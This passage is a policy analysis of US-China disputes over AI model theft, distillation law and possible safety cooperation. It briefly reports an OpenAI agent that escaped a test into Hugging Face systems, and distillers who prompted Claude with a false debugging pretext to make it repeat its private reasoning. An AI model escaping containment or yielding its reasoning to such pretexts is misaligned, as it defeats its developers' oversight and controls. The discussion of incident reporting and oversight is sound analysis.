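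Still, there are good reasons to believe the fall was real. FireEye had no commercial motive to report one. When it announced in August 2016 that it would lay off about a tenth of its staff, its executives blamed the downturn in Chinese activity, according to MIT Technology Review. The heads of the National Security Agency (NSA) and the CIA, who had their own sources, also said Chinese hacking had declined. Porter went further in 2017 and put the theft of American intellectual property after the agreement at close to zero. FireEye's customers included more than half of the Fortune 500, and although he conceded that the company might have missed some thefts, he thought it almost impossible that the old volume could have continued without any victim or security firm noticing.

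### Signs that the hacking continued or moved

CrowdStrike, a competitor of FireEye, accused China of breaking the agreement within weeks. Menn (2015) reported in *China tried to hack U.S. firms even after cyber pact* that CrowdStrike's software had blocked attempts to enter at least seven American companies, five in technology and two in pharmaceuticals. Addady (2015) reported in *Cybersecurity firm says China is still hacking American companies, despite agreement* that CrowdStrike's timeline listed 11 attempts, the first on September 26, before Xi had left the United States. CrowdStrike traced the attempts to the Chinese government with "a high degree of confidence", but its co-founder Dmitri Alperovitch told eWEEK that the company had no specific information about the chain of command.

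These findings are compatible with FireEye's, because FireEye counted only successful entries and the attempts that CrowdStrike blocked would not appear in its total. Three weeks is also a short time for an order to reach every unit and contractor, if Beijing gave one. The attempts on pharmaceutical companies still fit poorly with the view that China complied at once, since it is hard to see what military purpose they served.

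Costin Raiu, research director of the Russian company Kaspersky Lab, however, said that Chinese-speaking groups went almost silent in the United States after the agreement, and in Britain after China's deal with London. They seemed to have turned to Russia, where their attacks had risen by 300% in two months, according to Dark Reading's *Chinese Cyberspies Pivot To Russia In Wake Of Obama-Xi Pact* (2016). The Japan Times (2016) reported that Kaspersky later counted 194 Chinese attacks on Russian industries, including defense, nuclear power and aviation, in the first seven months of 2016, compared with 72 in all of 2015. The monthly average rose from six to almost 28.

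In May 2015, China and Russia promised not to hack each other. CrowdStrike's head of intelligence told Dark Reading that China broke this promise almost immediately. That fits the case for penalties, because Russia is not known to have threatened anything like the American sanctions. But the Russian agreement, as CrowdStrike described it, banned every kind of hacking, while the American one did not cover military and political spying. China may have broken the Russian agreement because it was broader. The Council on Foreign Relations' *A Fancy Bear Finds Its Way Into the Middle Kingdom* adds that some of the hackers in Russia may have been freelancers looking for work now that American targets were off limits.

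By late 2017 American complaints had resumed. In November the Justice Department charged three employees of Boyusec, a Chinese security company, with hacking Moody's Analytics, Siemens and the satellite-navigation company Trimble for commercial advantage. In CrowdStrike's data for the first half of 2018, China was again the most active state behind intrusions. In November 2018 Rob Joyce, a senior NSA official, said that China was "well beyond the bounds" of the agreement. He also said attacks had fallen "dramatically" since 2015, according to the South China Morning Post's *Is China violating anti-hacking agreement with the US?*, which reports that China's foreign ministry said the accusation had no factual basis. According to Bloomberg, Joyce dated the deterioration to the previous year and attributed the new attempts to people based in China, but only sometimes to the government itself.

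### Why it fell and why it came back

The decline began too early for the agreement to have been its main cause. Exposure and indictments fit the timing better, since the decline began soon after the Justice Department charged the five officers in May 2014. But they may have changed who did the hacking more than how much of it China wanted. According to Segal's *The Top Five Cyber Policy Developments of 2015*, American officials told the *Washington Post* that the indictments had moved much of the activity from the army to the Ministry of State Security, China's civilian intelligence service.

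Xi's campaign to reform the army also began before the agreement. Some of the commercial hacking may have been a private business that officers ran on the side. The indictment alleged that a state-owned company had hired Unit 61398 to build a secret database of corporate intelligence. James Lewis of the Center for Strategic and International Studies told MIT Technology Review that China was keeping the agreement because it wanted to modernize its army and reduce corruption. He said that ending this trade did little harm to China as a whole but was a huge loss for individual companies and army units. The formula treats a government as a single decision-maker, but here the officers gained from the hacking while the leadership faced the sanctions. A leader who cannot control such officers cannot keep a no-theft promise, even if he wants to. Xi's reforms may therefore have made the agreement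 possible as well as directly reducing the hacking.

Greater stealth is the hardest explanation to dismiss. Michael Chertoff, a former secretary of homeland security, suspected Chinese hackers had been told to keep stealing whatever was worth it, but less obviously. The China scholar Greg Austin thought they had stopped taking everything they could and begun choosing their targets, which would reduce the number of break-ins without necessarily reducing what China learned. CrowdStrike's *An End to “Smash-and-Grab” and a Move to More Targeted Approaches* describes a targeted attempt in October 2017, when a group attacked a think tank's server, apparently to get at a military research project.

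The location of the decline helps distinguish between these explanations. Army reform and better tradecraft should have reduced visible intrusions everywhere, whereas American pressure should have reduced them mainly in the United States. Kaspersky's figures for Russia suggest that pressure was the cause, as does the increase in Southeast Asia that Segal and Laskai report. FireEye found an overall decline across the United States and 25 other countries, which suggests reform or stealth, but it published no monthly figures by country. Each company also detects intrusions best where it has customers. Most likely, American pressure and Xi's reforms together caused most of the decline, stealth exaggerated it somewhat, and the agreement itself at most helped to prolong it.

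This weakens the case for penalties less than it may seem, because that case never depended on a signed agreement. The record does not establish how much an agreement adds to the threats and indictments that a country can make without one.

Segal and Laskai offer two explanations for the return of the hacking. Beijing may never have intended to stop, and the lull may have lasted only while the work passed from noisy army units to the more skilled Ministry of State Security. Or Chinese leaders may have decided that the agreement was no longer worth keeping, because the Trump administration was imposing tariffs, restricting Chinese investment and shutting out Chinese telecommunications companies. In the formula's terms, V had fallen. P had fallen too, since Washington was still answering theft with indictments of people it could seldom bring to trial. At the end of 2018 Segal and Laskai were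 still urging it to sanction the companies that benefited from the theft. The timing fits both explanations, so a future promise would need monitoring good enough to catch the ministry's better hackers and benefits that a trade dispute could not wipe out.

The evidence for the 2015 agreement's success is also mainly a fall in the number of intrusions, which is a poor measure for AI theft. Before 2014 Chinese hackers were stealing from many companies, so a drop from 70 active compromises to a few was a great relief even if some thefts went undetected. The most valuable AI weights belong to a handful of companies, and a single successful theft yields the whole model. The former NSA official Dave Aitel, whom Segal quotes, described the change in Chinese methods this way: "You don’t have to hack EVERYTHING if you can hack ANYTHING". Aitel thought that this made cooperation easier. For an AI company,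 however, a promise that cut the number of attacks by nine-tenths could still fail to protect its model.

### Theft for profit and theft for security

The 2015 clause applied only to theft intended to help companies compete. American officials had insisted on this limit because they regarded spying for national security as something all states do. When hackers apparently working for China took the records of 22 million people from the US Office of Personnel Management, the director of national intelligence, James Clapper, said he "kind of salutes them". Few other countries had distinguished between commercial and national security spying in this way, but China accepted the distinction in the agreement with Obama and in later ones with Britain, Canada and Australia.

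Commercial theft is hard to distinguish from spying for national security when a technology has both civilian and military uses. Segal and Laskai note that the agreement might not cover attacks on defense contractors or makers of such technology, because the thief could claim a security motive. FireEye often could not tell whether hackers who took navigation technology were working for the military or for a company, because that depends on what happens to the files afterward in China. Porter treated the continued theft of defense and dual-use technology as ordinary spying and did not count it against the agreement.

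Frontier weights are dual-use in this sense, because the same model can write a company's software and search an enemy's networks for flaws. Lohn points out that in 2025, before Anthropic announced Mythos, the AI company XBow had already found more vulnerabilities than any human on a leading list of bug hunters. If Chinese intelligence stole such a model, Beijing could say that it needed to know what the model could do to Chinese networks, and Washington would have no clear answer under the 2015 wording. If the ministry later passed the weights to a Chinese company, Washington would have to prove that the ministry had meant to do so from the start.

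The agreement's wording leaves other gaps. It covers only "cyber-enabled" theft, not an engineer who memorizes a training method or leaves with a drive. It also forbids a government to "knowingly support" theft, but not merely to know about it. In September 2026, American agencies charged that Beijing was probably aware of the distillation campaigns. That awareness would not be a breach even if everyone agreed that distillation was theft.

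Negotiators could avoid the question of motive by having each side promise not to take the other's weights for any purpose. Investigators would then have to show only who took the files. But the promise would also bind American intelligence agencies, which would have to give up stealing the models that the Chinese military uses. Obama's argument that the United States was giving up nothing would no longer apply. Beijing would also bring up American spying. Trump told reporters that he had brought up cybersecurity with Xi in May 2026 and that Xi had talked about American attacks in China, according to CSIS's *What the Trump-Xi Summit Revealed, and Left Unsaid, About U.S.-China Tech Competition*.

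Military value also raises G. Suppose the stolen weights in the earlier example are worth $30 billion instead of $10 billion because they help with cyberwarfare as well as business. In good times the promise would hold only if the victim had more than a 75% chance of detecting the theft and tracing it. In bad times it would fail even if detection were certain, because the thief would have only $20 billion to lose.

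## The case that the accusations are unfair: Beijing and the defenders of distillation

A penalty can make both governments keep a promise only if they agree on what would break it. Washington calls unauthorized distillation theft, while Beijing calls it a normal way to build models and says that American companies do it too. Several American legal scholars agree with parts of Beijing's position.

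The Chinese government set out its position in two statements. In July 2026 American officials accused Moonshot of distilling Anthropic's Fable 5 model and threatened sanctions. The Ministry of Commerce replied in *MOFCOM Spokesperson’s Remarks on the U.S. Announcement of Plans to Investigate* that the charge had no factual or legal basis, and called it "AI hegemonism". On September 9, the day after the American security agencies published their advisory, the ministry issued a longer reply, *Ministry of Commerce spokesperson responds to US cybersecurity advisory* (2026), which described distillation as a neutral technique that lets models learn from one another and helps poorer countries catch up.

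### Whether China's progress is its own

Foreign ministry spokesperson Mao Ning attributed China's AI development to "high-level technological self-reliance and strength", according to *China hits back at US claims of 'malicious' AI distillation* (ABC News, 2026). The commerce ministry pointed out that Chinese models now appear very soon after the American ones they are accused of copying. *AI experts blast US claims of ‘IP theft’ by Moonshot’s Kimi K3* (Shen, 2026) reports a Moonshot employee's joke that his company must have trained its Kimi K3 model in the 15 days after Fable 5 went public. The dates make it unlikely that K3 owes most of its ability to Fable. But a developer can add distilled data late in training, and the American agencies allege distillation of several models since at least late 2024.

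An American company's model is better evidence that Chinese developers do original work. Thinking Machines, founded by OpenAI's former chief technology officer Mira Murati, released an open-weight model called Inkling in July 2026. Inkling is a "mixture of experts", a model with many specialized parts, only a few of which process any given token. The company says the design largely follows that of DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model. Murati's engineers could have used any published design, and they would have been unlikely to choose this one if DeepSeek only copied American models.

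Original research doesn't rule out distillation, however. Alberto, in *White House’s Response to China Lacks Confidence in America*, thinks Moonshot may have talented people and may also have distilled. *Ministry of Commerce Press Spokesperson Answers Reporter’s Question*, a translation from Georgetown's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, notes that the ministry's July statement denied that Chinese companies had distilled American models while calling the practice widespread in both countries. The two claims fit together awkwardly, because if the practice is widespread, Chinese companies presumably distill too. In September the ministry denied only "industrial-scale" distillation, which fits better with the rest of its argument.

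### American use of Chinese models' outputs

Hardly anyone disputes that distillation is ordinary. Kobie (2026) reported in *What is AI distillation?* that the American agencies called it "legitimate and useful" in the same advisory that condemned the Chinese campaigns. Musk testified that AI companies generally distill each other's models, according to Sokhansanj.

The ministry said in July that "many" American companies had distilled Chinese models. In September it said that the companies' own research reports disclosed they had "extensively distilled Chinese models", in the English version published by the state newspaper as Global Times' *China rejects US claim of AI distillation*. It named no company, but Thinking Machines fits the description because it used distillation, in the sense at issue here, to train its model Inkling. After the initial training on 45 trillion tokens, it started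 the next stage by training Inkling on answers that open-weight models had generated, including Moonshot's Kimi K2.5.

The company says that this step took a small fraction of the computing power. Most went to reinforcement learning, in which Inkling made more than 30 million attempts at tasks and training rewarded the good ones. But computing power is a poor measure of what the borrowed answers contributed, because training on them gave Inkling the initial skill it needed to learn much from many of those attempts. A Chinese developer could make the same claim about training on a small amount of data from Claude.

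Bloomberg also reported that Meta used Alibaba's Qwen, along with open models from Google and OpenAI, to train a model code-named Avocado. Chow and Jiang, in *AI race*, relayed the report as a likely win for Chinese AI. The Inkling disclosure and this one press report show that the practice exists, but not that it is extensive. Many more American companies run Chinese models in their products, but that is different from training a new model on those models' outputs.

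The larger difficulty for Beijing is that Thinking Machines had permission. Moonshot lets anyone download Kimi K2.5 and use it commercially, with attribution, under a modified version of a standard open-source license, according to *Kimi K2.5 Creates Its Own Workforce*. The headline of 凤凰网科技's *沿用DeepSeek架构，美国大模型开始抄中国作业* (2026), a commentary on a Chinese news portal, says that American models have begun copying China's homework, but the commentary finds no fault with borrowing from open models, since their developers allow it. It mocks Inkling instead for costing more to use than the Chinese models it learned from and still scoring below them on several tests.

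### The charge of hypocrisy over training data

Critics of the American companies can draw a closer parallel with the books and websites those companies trained on. In September 2025 Anthropic agreed to pay $1.5 billion to settle a lawsuit by authors who accused it of downloading pirated books in bulk. Lichtenberg (2026), in *Anthropic claims 3 Chinese companies ripped it off*, puts the payment at about $3,000 for each of roughly 500,000 works and also mentions a case over content taken from Reddit. When Anthropic accused three Chinese laboratories five months later, many commentators were unsympathetic. Thinking Machines acknowledges that Inkling's training data includes public material that "may be subject to intellectual property protection", according to The Decoder's *Ex-OpenAI CTO Murati's Thinking Machines drops Inkling*.

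Henderson, a computer scientist at Princeton, and Lemley, a law professor at Stanford, made the same complaint before the current quarrel. In *The Mirage of Artificial Intelligence Terms of Use Restrictions* (2025), they observe that companies which trained on content scraped from others now use their terms of use to stop anyone from doing the same to them.

American developers answer that training on public material is fair use, an exception in American copyright law. The ruling in the authors' case partly supported them. In June 2025 the judge, William Alsup, held that training on lawfully bought books was fair use but that building a library of pirated copies was not. He treated learning from a text as a separate question from how the company obtained it. If the same principle applied to distillation, a Chinese developer could learn from Claude's output but would be responsible for lying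 to get it. It is therefore fair to accuse an American company of hypocrisy if it calls the learning itself theft, but that accusation does not answer a complaint about false accounts.

### Containment and American spying

The commerce ministry says that Washington has tied the interests of a few companies to national security to preserve a monopoly on computing power and data. A lot of money is at stake. *How the US and China Can Step Back from the Battle* (MacCarthy, 2026) cites an estimate that Chinese open models account for more than a third of business use on OpenRouter, a service that gives developers access to many models. MacCarthy compares a possible ban on them to the tariffs that keep cheap Chinese electric cars out of the United States. 凤凰网科技 likewise argues in its commentary that Inkling can find buyers despite its scores because American companies worry about the legal risk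 of relying on Chinese models. The ministry said in July that nearly 200 American startups had asked their government not to cut off access to those models.

American officials and companies are fairly open about the aim of containment. Part of Anthropic's complaint in February was that distillation undermines export controls, which are meant to limit what Chinese developers can build. Kratsios accused Moonshot of distilling Fable and of obtaining advanced Nvidia servers in the same short announcement. He published no evidence for it, as Alberto complains. Just Security, which favors sanctions, acknowledged in the spring that the debate had relied on disclosures by the companies that said they were victims. The September advisory contained more detail. A commercial or strategic motive is a good reason to ask for evidence, but it doesn't make an accusation false.

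Beijing's general complaint about American spying is well founded. In 2014 *The New York Times* and *Der Spiegel* reported, from documents Snowden had leaked, that the NSA had broken into Huawei's servers and taken source code for some of its products. American officials replied that they did not pass such secrets to American companies, the distinction on which the 2015 agreement was based. The charge is much weaker when applied to AI, because there is no public evidence that an American agency has stolen a Chinese AI model. MacCarthy reports that Chinese authorities told users in 2026 to uninstall Anthropic's models, saying that flaws in them would allow American surveillance, but that claim is about watching users rather than stealing models.

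As long as Chinese developers publish their best weights, such an agency has little to steal. But MacCarthy wrote in July that China was moving toward requiring its most capable models to stay closed. If it does, a no-theft promise will protect Chinese weights as well as American ones, and Beijing will have more reason to want it.

### Whether unauthorized distillation is theft

Lee (2026) argues in *The Law of Knowledge Distillation* that the legal stakes depend on how the distiller got access to the teacher model and which contracts or statutes limited that access. Under American law, a company could try four kinds of claim.

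The most obvious legal claim against distillation is breach of contract. OpenAI's terms forbid customers to use outputs "to develop models that compete with OpenAI", a clause reproduced in *Can LLM Watermarks Robustly Prevent Unauthorized Knowledge Distillation?* (2025). Henderson and Lemley doubt that courts would enforce such clauses. Federal copyright law overrides state-law claims that are equivalent to copyright claims, so if nobody owns a model's answers, a court may refuse to let a contract create that ownership. American appeals courts disagree about how broadly this rule applies. When Henderson and Lemley wrote, companies had suspended accounts, but no developer had gone to court over its terms.

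A contract also binds only those who accept it, as Guan points out in *Towards a Balanced Legal Framework of AI Distillation*. Some foreign developers buy records of legitimate customers' conversations with American models, according to Tom's Hardware's *US frontier AI companies warn authorities over sophisticated distillation attacks* (2026). These buyers may never have agreed to the model companies' terms. Even a proven breach of contract is not theft. Sokhansanj objects that the word "theft" would have no limit if it covered every violation of a company's terms.

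Copyright is the weakest claim. American law requires a human author, and the US Copyright Office concluded in January 2025 that writing a prompt generally isn't enough to make someone the author of the output, according to Fenwick's *DeepSeek, Model Distillation, and the Future of AI IP Protection*. Philipp's *From Prompt to Clone* (2026) finds that distillation is unlikely to infringe copyright under existing law. Henderson and Lemley think that even a model's weights may be too functional to qualify for copyright. Someone who copied the weights from a company's servers could still be held responsible under other laws, which cover the break-in and the loss of the secret.

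Lawyers disagree most about trade secrets. Information qualifies as a trade secret only if its owner takes reasonable steps to hide it, and Sokhansanj argues that ordinary outputs fail this test because anyone with an account can get them. The best reply is the theory, described in Mondaq's *Understanding AI Distillation in the Trade Secret Context*, that the secret is the whole body of what the model has learned rather than any single answer, and that the owner chose to make it available only through controlled access.

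*Compulife v. Newman* lends this some support. The defendants had allegedly collected so many free life-insurance quotes from a website that they obtained enough of the underlying database to compete with it. A federal appeals court let the claim proceed even though each quote was public. Sokhansanj considers the comparison a stretch, because the case also involved a proprietary database and copied software code. The federal trade secrets statute doesn't settle the matter either. It lists misrepresentation among the improper ways to obtain a secret, but it exempts reverse engineering, or studying a product to work out how it functions. A distiller who uses false accounts arguably does both. Sarah Tishler, a trade-secret lawyer, told *The New York Times* that the legality of distillation is unclear and that courts haven't explicitly ruled on it, according to Beck Reed Riden's *The New York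 Times Features Sarah Tishler’s Analysis of Legal Gray Areas*.

The claim would be stronger if a distiller obtained something that no ordinary customer receives, such as a model's full private reasoning. Sokhansanj wrote in July that there was no evidence of this. Tom's Hardware reports that in September Anthropic described attempts to obtain such reasoning, using prompts that told Claude it was in a debugging session and should repeat its earlier reasoning word for word.

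The last possibility is the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, the main federal law against hacking. In *Van Buren v. United States* (2021), the Supreme Court held that a police officer who took money to search a license-plate database had not exceeded his authorized access, because his login entitled him to use the database, whatever his reason. By the same logic, a customer who trains a model on Claude's answers does not exceed his access, even if he misuses what he is allowed to see. That changes if Anthropic blocks him and he returns under another name. Sokhansanj compares this to *United States v. Cuomo*, in which an appeals court upheld convictions of people who entered others' credentials on a public state website to extract protected records. In such a case, the statute would punish the deceptive entry, but the training that followed would not be an offense in itself.

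The table applies these arguments to five kinds of conduct. Apart from the first and last rows, no American court has settled the answers.

| Conduct | Breach of contract | Hacking law | Trade-secret law |
|---|---|---|---|
| Copying weights from a company's servers | Only if the thief had a contract, as an employee would | Yes, if an outsider breaks in | Yes |
| Distilling through an honest account, against the terms | Yes, if the terms are enforceable | Probably not | Unlikely |
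| Distilling through false accounts after the owner blocks access | Yes, if the terms are enforceable | Possibly | Doubtful, but arguable |
| Training on conversations bought from real customers | Perhaps by the customers, not the buyer | Probably not | Unlikely |
| Training on an open model's outputs, as its license allows | No | No | No |

Chinese law is less favorable to distillers than the ministry's statements suggest. The Anti-Unfair Competition Law, revised in 2025, forbids businesses to use fraud or bypass technical controls to obtain data that another business lawfully holds. Whether a model's answers count as such data is untested, but using false accounts resembles the conduct the law describes. Chinese courts have also protected models against direct copying. In 2025 the Beijing Intellectual Property Court ruled for Douyin, TikTok's Chinese sister company, against a rival that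 had copied the structure and parameters of a model for turning photographs into cartoons. Chinese and American law therefore treat stolen weights similarly, and possibly deception too, but they have no shared position on learning from a model's outputs.

### The American reply, and what a promise could say

American officials say they object to covert campaigns, not to distillation itself. Kratsios praised the legitimate use of distillation to make smaller models, and Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said that "open source is not open season on American IP". According to the September advisory, Chinese companies send requests through several routes to gain unauthorized access, and buy premium subscriptions in bulk for teams of developers to share. Anthropic alleges thousands of fraudulent accounts.

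Scale is the least useful feature in this reply for distinguishing acceptable from unacceptable distillation. A company may distill an open model as heavily as it likes, while using even one false account is deceptive. Deception and evasion do distinguish the alleged campaigns from Inkling, whose makers had a license and published what they did.

Beijing argues that American companies leave Chinese developers no legitimate way to buy access to their models. The ministry calls the companies' geographic restrictions 霸王条款 ("overlord clauses"), a common Chinese term for conditions that a powerful seller imposes on customers. The complaint would carry more weight if China allowed the products in, but MacCarthy notes that Beijing has not approved any American model for use in China and that its authorities have quietly tolerated access through foreign intermediaries. To become ordinary customers,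 Chinese developers would need permission from both the American companies and Beijing.

An agreement that banned "theft of AI technology" without defining it would probably collapse at the first accusation of distillation. Washington would announce a breach and impose the agreed penalty, and Beijing would think it was being punished for something it had never promised to stop. Naming distillation in the text would not help, because Beijing would have to concede that its companies' normal practice is theft. A rule against training on any material whose owner objects would also apply to American developers who scrape books and websites.

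Negotiators could leave out distillation and cover only weights, on which the two countries' laws already largely agree. But the United States could still sanction distillers, and the ministry has said that China will retaliate if it does, which could undermine the promise about weights too. Negotiators could instead forbid specific conduct, such as using false identities or returning under a new name after a company blocks an account, without deciding whether the training that follows is theft. This would not stop anyone from buying customers' conversations. It would also require Beijing to police its own companies for the benefit of American companies that refuse to sell to them, and Beijing would probably want those sales restrictions eased in return.

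## The case for cooperating on shared risks without settling the theft dispute

Governments that cannot agree on what counts as theft may still agree that an AI model should not help anyone make a biological weapon. Some analysts therefore want the United States and China to work together on such dangers now and leave the intellectual property dispute for later. They assume that each side will keep suspecting the other of theft, so they look for kinds of cooperation in which a suspicious government has little to lose.

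### Acting in parallel

Matt Sheehan, who studies Chinese AI at the Carnegie Endowment, a Washington think tank, calls this approach "AI safety in parallel" in *A Path Forward on AI Safety for the United States and China* (2026). In his account, each country takes precautions because it thinks its own security requires them, whatever the other does. The important decisions are then domestic, and talks help each side make them well. American experts might explain how they test whether a model can evade its operators' control, and Chinese officials might explain how they register and test models nationwide, which Sheehan thinks they have done without slowing the industry much.

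A country keeps a promise not to steal only while it expects to lose more than it gains by breaking it. Parallel action requires no promise, so a country takes a precaution whenever the benefit to itself exceeds the cost. Suppose, with invented figures, that testing every new model would cost a country $8 billion a year and prevent $6 billion of expected harm to it. The country won't test. If advice from the other side's experts halves the cost, it will start testing, and nobody will need to check that it does.

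But some precautions are worthwhile only if both countries take them. Suppose that holding back a risky model costs a country $10 billion and prevents $6 billion of harm to each of the two. Neither country will do it alone, because it would lose $4 billion, but each would gain $2 billion if both did it. Parallel action cannot produce that restraint. The countries would have to promise it to each other, and violations would be difficult to detect and penalize. Sheehan concedes that his approach may not be enough, and he treats binding agreements as a bonus.

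He considers trust between the two governments "unrealistic and unnecessary". If Chinese officials say they are testing for some danger, the Americans cannot take their word for it. But a long technical conversation usually reveals whether the other side has thought hard about the problem. This helps because leaders who hear nothing tend to assume that their rival is ignoring safety. It is still weak evidence of what a government does, since its delegation can understand a risk even if the government does nothing about it.

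MacCarthy and Schonander propose an exchange of technical methods, which they call "parallel", a word they take from Sheehan. Their short agenda covers cyberattacks, errors such as defective code that could damage critical infrastructure, and help with biological, chemical or nuclear weapons. Experts from the two sides might also contact each other between meetings if something urgent happened. The talks would exclude chip export controls and Chinese access to American models. Sheehan also opposes offering chips in exchange for safety work, because he thinks a government that does such work only as a concession will do it badly.

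Chris McGuire, a former Biden administration official, wants tighter chip controls and a larger American lead, but he agrees that neither rules out cooperation on safety. He wants more from the talks than MacCarthy and Schonander do, including agreements that put some limits on AI development in both countries. They object that this would turn the talks into an arms control negotiation.

Cooperation could still turn into a bargain if the wrong people attend the talks. When the two governments met in Geneva in May 2024, Washington sent technical experts and Beijing sent political and foreign policy officials, and the conversation drifted to politics and trade. Not all Chinese scholars think in terms of parallel action, either. According to the newsletter AI Safety in China, Cai Cuihong of Fudan University names reciprocity as the first principle of cooperation and wants the two sides to exchange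 incident reports and methods of evaluating models. MacCarthy and Schonander also want both sides to share. But once each side starts counting what it has received, the exchange begins to resemble a bargain.

Earlier talks give little reason for high hopes. Camp and Bachman (2025), in *Challenges and Opportunities for US-China Collaboration on Artificial Intelligence Governance*, called the outcomes to that point modest and considered the 2024 statement on human control of nuclear weapons the most significant. A defender of parallel action can answer that signed statements are the wrong measure because the aim is safer models in each country, but outsiders can rarely tell whether a conversation between experts made any model safer.

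Americans have selfish reasons to want safer Chinese models. Tech Policy Press' *Trump-Xi Summit in Beijing Should Make Shared AI Risks a Priority* cites a finding that Moonshot's Kimi K2.5, which anyone in the world can download, refuses requests for help with biological weapons less reliably than American models do. The article adds that a cyberattack that shut down much of China's manufacturing would disrupt the world economy about as much as the COVID pandemic did.

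### What joint safety work could give away

When the Trump administration announced its plan for AI talks in May 2026, Senator Richard Blumenthal, a Democrat, told Semafor that they would probably involve "intellectual property theft". Other senators from both parties were open to the talks. Blumenthal did not explain how the theft would occur, but RAND's *How Might the United States Engage with China on AI Security* (2025) describes one way American know-how could reach China without a break-in. Many techniques that make a model safer also make it more capable. For example, reinforcement learning from human feedback teaches a model to refuse harmful requests, but also makes it better at following ordinary instructions. An American expert who explained such a technique in the name of safety would be giving away a valuable algorithmic secret.

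Sheehan proposes weighing a technique's effect on safety against its effect on capability. If it would make a model 25% safer and only 2% more capable, he argues, Americans should want even their adversaries to use it. The principle is sensible but hard to apply, because safety and capability have no common unit and an expert may not know what a technique will do for a rival's model until the rival has tried it.

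Bucknall, Siddiqui and colleagues (2025), in *In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?*, approach the problem by subject. They ask whether cooperation in a given area would push the most advanced AI forward everywhere, help a rival catch up, expose other sensitive information, or give a hostile partner an opening to do harm. They apply these questions to four areas:

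| Area of work | Could it help a rival catch up? | Could it expose sensitive information? | Could a partner use it to do harm? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Verification: ways to confirm a claim about an AI system | Seldom, if both sides already know what is claimed | Yes, if it requires details of chips or data centers | Yes, by hiding a flaw in the checking tool |
| Protocols: written procedures and standards | Hardly, if they record what both sides know | Little, if the parties avoid sensitive subjects | Not directly, though a country can promote standards that favor its own companies |
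| Infrastructure: shared computers and research software | Yes, but both sides would have the same tools | Yes, if it builds on existing national systems | Yes, by misusing the computers or tampering with the software |
| Evaluations: tests of what a model can do | Yes, if they include ways to get the best performance from it | Yes for cyberattack tests, little for tests of false or biased answers | Little with shared test questions, more with joint testing |

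Bucknall and colleagues judge verification research and protocols the least risky of the four areas. Confirming something a developer has already stated, such as how much computing power a training run used, adds little to anyone's ability to build models, though actual inspections could reveal much more. If the partners worry that one of them will plant a flaw in a checking tool, they can publish its code and pay people to find faults. Protocols mostly put existing knowledge into an agreed form. However, Bucknall and colleagues did not compare the areas' benefits, so the least risky work may not be the most useful.

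A protocol for reporting accidents is a low-risk form of cooperation. In 2026 an OpenAI agent reportedly escaped from a test into systems at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, and an open model from the Chinese company Z.ai helped to contain it, according to Tsinghua CISS, a research center in Beijing. If the two countries had agreed to report every such escape, including the agent's task, what it reached and how people stopped it, a Chinese developer could have used the report to tighten its own test systems. It would not have learned how OpenAI trained the agent or gained access to OpenAI's computers. A human thief might still be able to use the agent's route, so the company should fix the hole before describing it.

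Tests of dangerous abilities are much riskier to share. An evaluator who prompts a model poorly may conclude that it can't do something it can. Evaluators therefore use elicitation techniques, which draw out a model's best performance. One early technique, telling the model to "think step by step", improved results on many tasks, and some developers now build the instruction into their products.

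If a model solves 20 of 100 hacking exercises when the evaluator asks plainly, and 45 with a better technique, the evaluator has learned that the model is more dangerous than it first appeared. But a rival who receives the technique may get a similar improvement from its own model within hours, without training anything. The exercises are also useful to someone who wants a model that is good at hacking, because they measure progress. And if they imitate real power grids or banks, they may reveal where those are weak.

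This is awkward for supporters of parallel action. Sheehan thinks that ways of testing for dangerous abilities are among the most valuable things the two countries could share, and MacCarthy and Schonander put testing methods at the center of their exchange. Sheehan acknowledges that testing for an ability can be close to building it, and would share only general approaches if the details seemed too risky. Experts could also tell each other what they found without saying how they elicited it. Bucknall and colleagues suggest another subject, the systems that monitor and restrain a model in use, because evaluating them appears to carry less risk than evaluating the models.

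The objection also assumes that the methods are still secret, but much safety research is public. Bucknall and colleagues found that China overtook Britain in 2017 as the leading source of foreign co-authors for American AI safety researchers. An exchange between governments gives away only what the experts have not already published, and each government can decide beforehand what its experts may say. Such an exchange therefore leaks much less than an intrusion into a company's network, and it is easier to stop.

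### Nuclear locks and joint science

Supporters of cooperation on both sides cite the Cold War. A Chinese commentator pointed out in China Daily that Washington and Moscow worked together to reduce nuclear risks while competing fiercely. In the early 1960s, the United States gave the Soviet Union basic designs for permissive action links, locks that prevent anyone from setting off a nuclear weapon without authorization. The political scientist Jeffrey Ding examined such transfers in *Keep Your Enemies Safer* (2024), on which Bucknall and colleagues draw. Both governments saw the benefit of preventing an accidental war, and the early locks were simple enough to explain without giving away weapons secrets.

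In the early 1990s China asked for American help with similar locks, but the Clinton administration refused because it thought the information would reveal too much about the design of American weapons. It refused even though both countries still had an interest in preventing an unauthorized launch.

A nuclear lock makes a weapon safer without making it more destructive. RAND contrasts it with AI safety techniques, which often improve the model itself. The closest equivalents in AI are rules and devices outside the model, such as a requirement that two people approve an agent's access to a power grid. Training a model to be more obedient is a poor equivalent because it also makes the model more effective as a weapon.

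The US–China Science and Technology Agreement is a more recent example of cooperation. President Jimmy Carter and Deng Xiaoping signed it in 1979 as a framework for joint research. It lapsed in August 2024, but the two governments extended it for five years that December despite American complaints of technology theft and state-linked hacking, as The Washington Times (2024) reported.

They managed this mainly by excluding the disputed technologies. According to The Philadelphia Inquirer (2024), the State Department said the renewed agreement covers only basic research between governments, such as work on earthquake data, and "does not facilitate the development of critical and emerging technologies". Lan (2024), in *Sino-U.S. Tech Pact Renewed*, an article in a Chinese state magazine, lists artificial intelligence among the exclusions. The agreement is therefore evidence that the two countries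 can cooperate during a theft dispute, but not that they can cooperate on the technology they accuse each other of stealing.

The U.S.-China science and technology agreement has a mixed record. CSIS's *The U.S.-China Science and Technology Cooperation Agreement Is Not Yet Obsolete* credits joint research with helping to prevent millions of birth defects and improving the seasonal flu vaccine. But China has reportedly withheld flu strains needed for American vaccines, according to the Congressional Research Service's *U.S.-China Science and Technology Cooperation Agreement* (2024). In 2017, American patent officials also identified more than 400 Chinese patents linked to projects under the agreement. China had commercialized them without any commercial benefit to the United States, an uneven outcome that did not require theft.

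The intellectual-property terms, which date from a 2018 revision, cover ownership of joint inventions, not theft. They call for the two sides to negotiate ownership and let visiting researchers discuss their rights in what they create. The drafters were working around a Chinese regulation under which whoever improved an imported technology, usually the Chinese partner, owned the improvement. The United States challenged the regulation at the World Trade Organization in 2018, and China revised it the next year.

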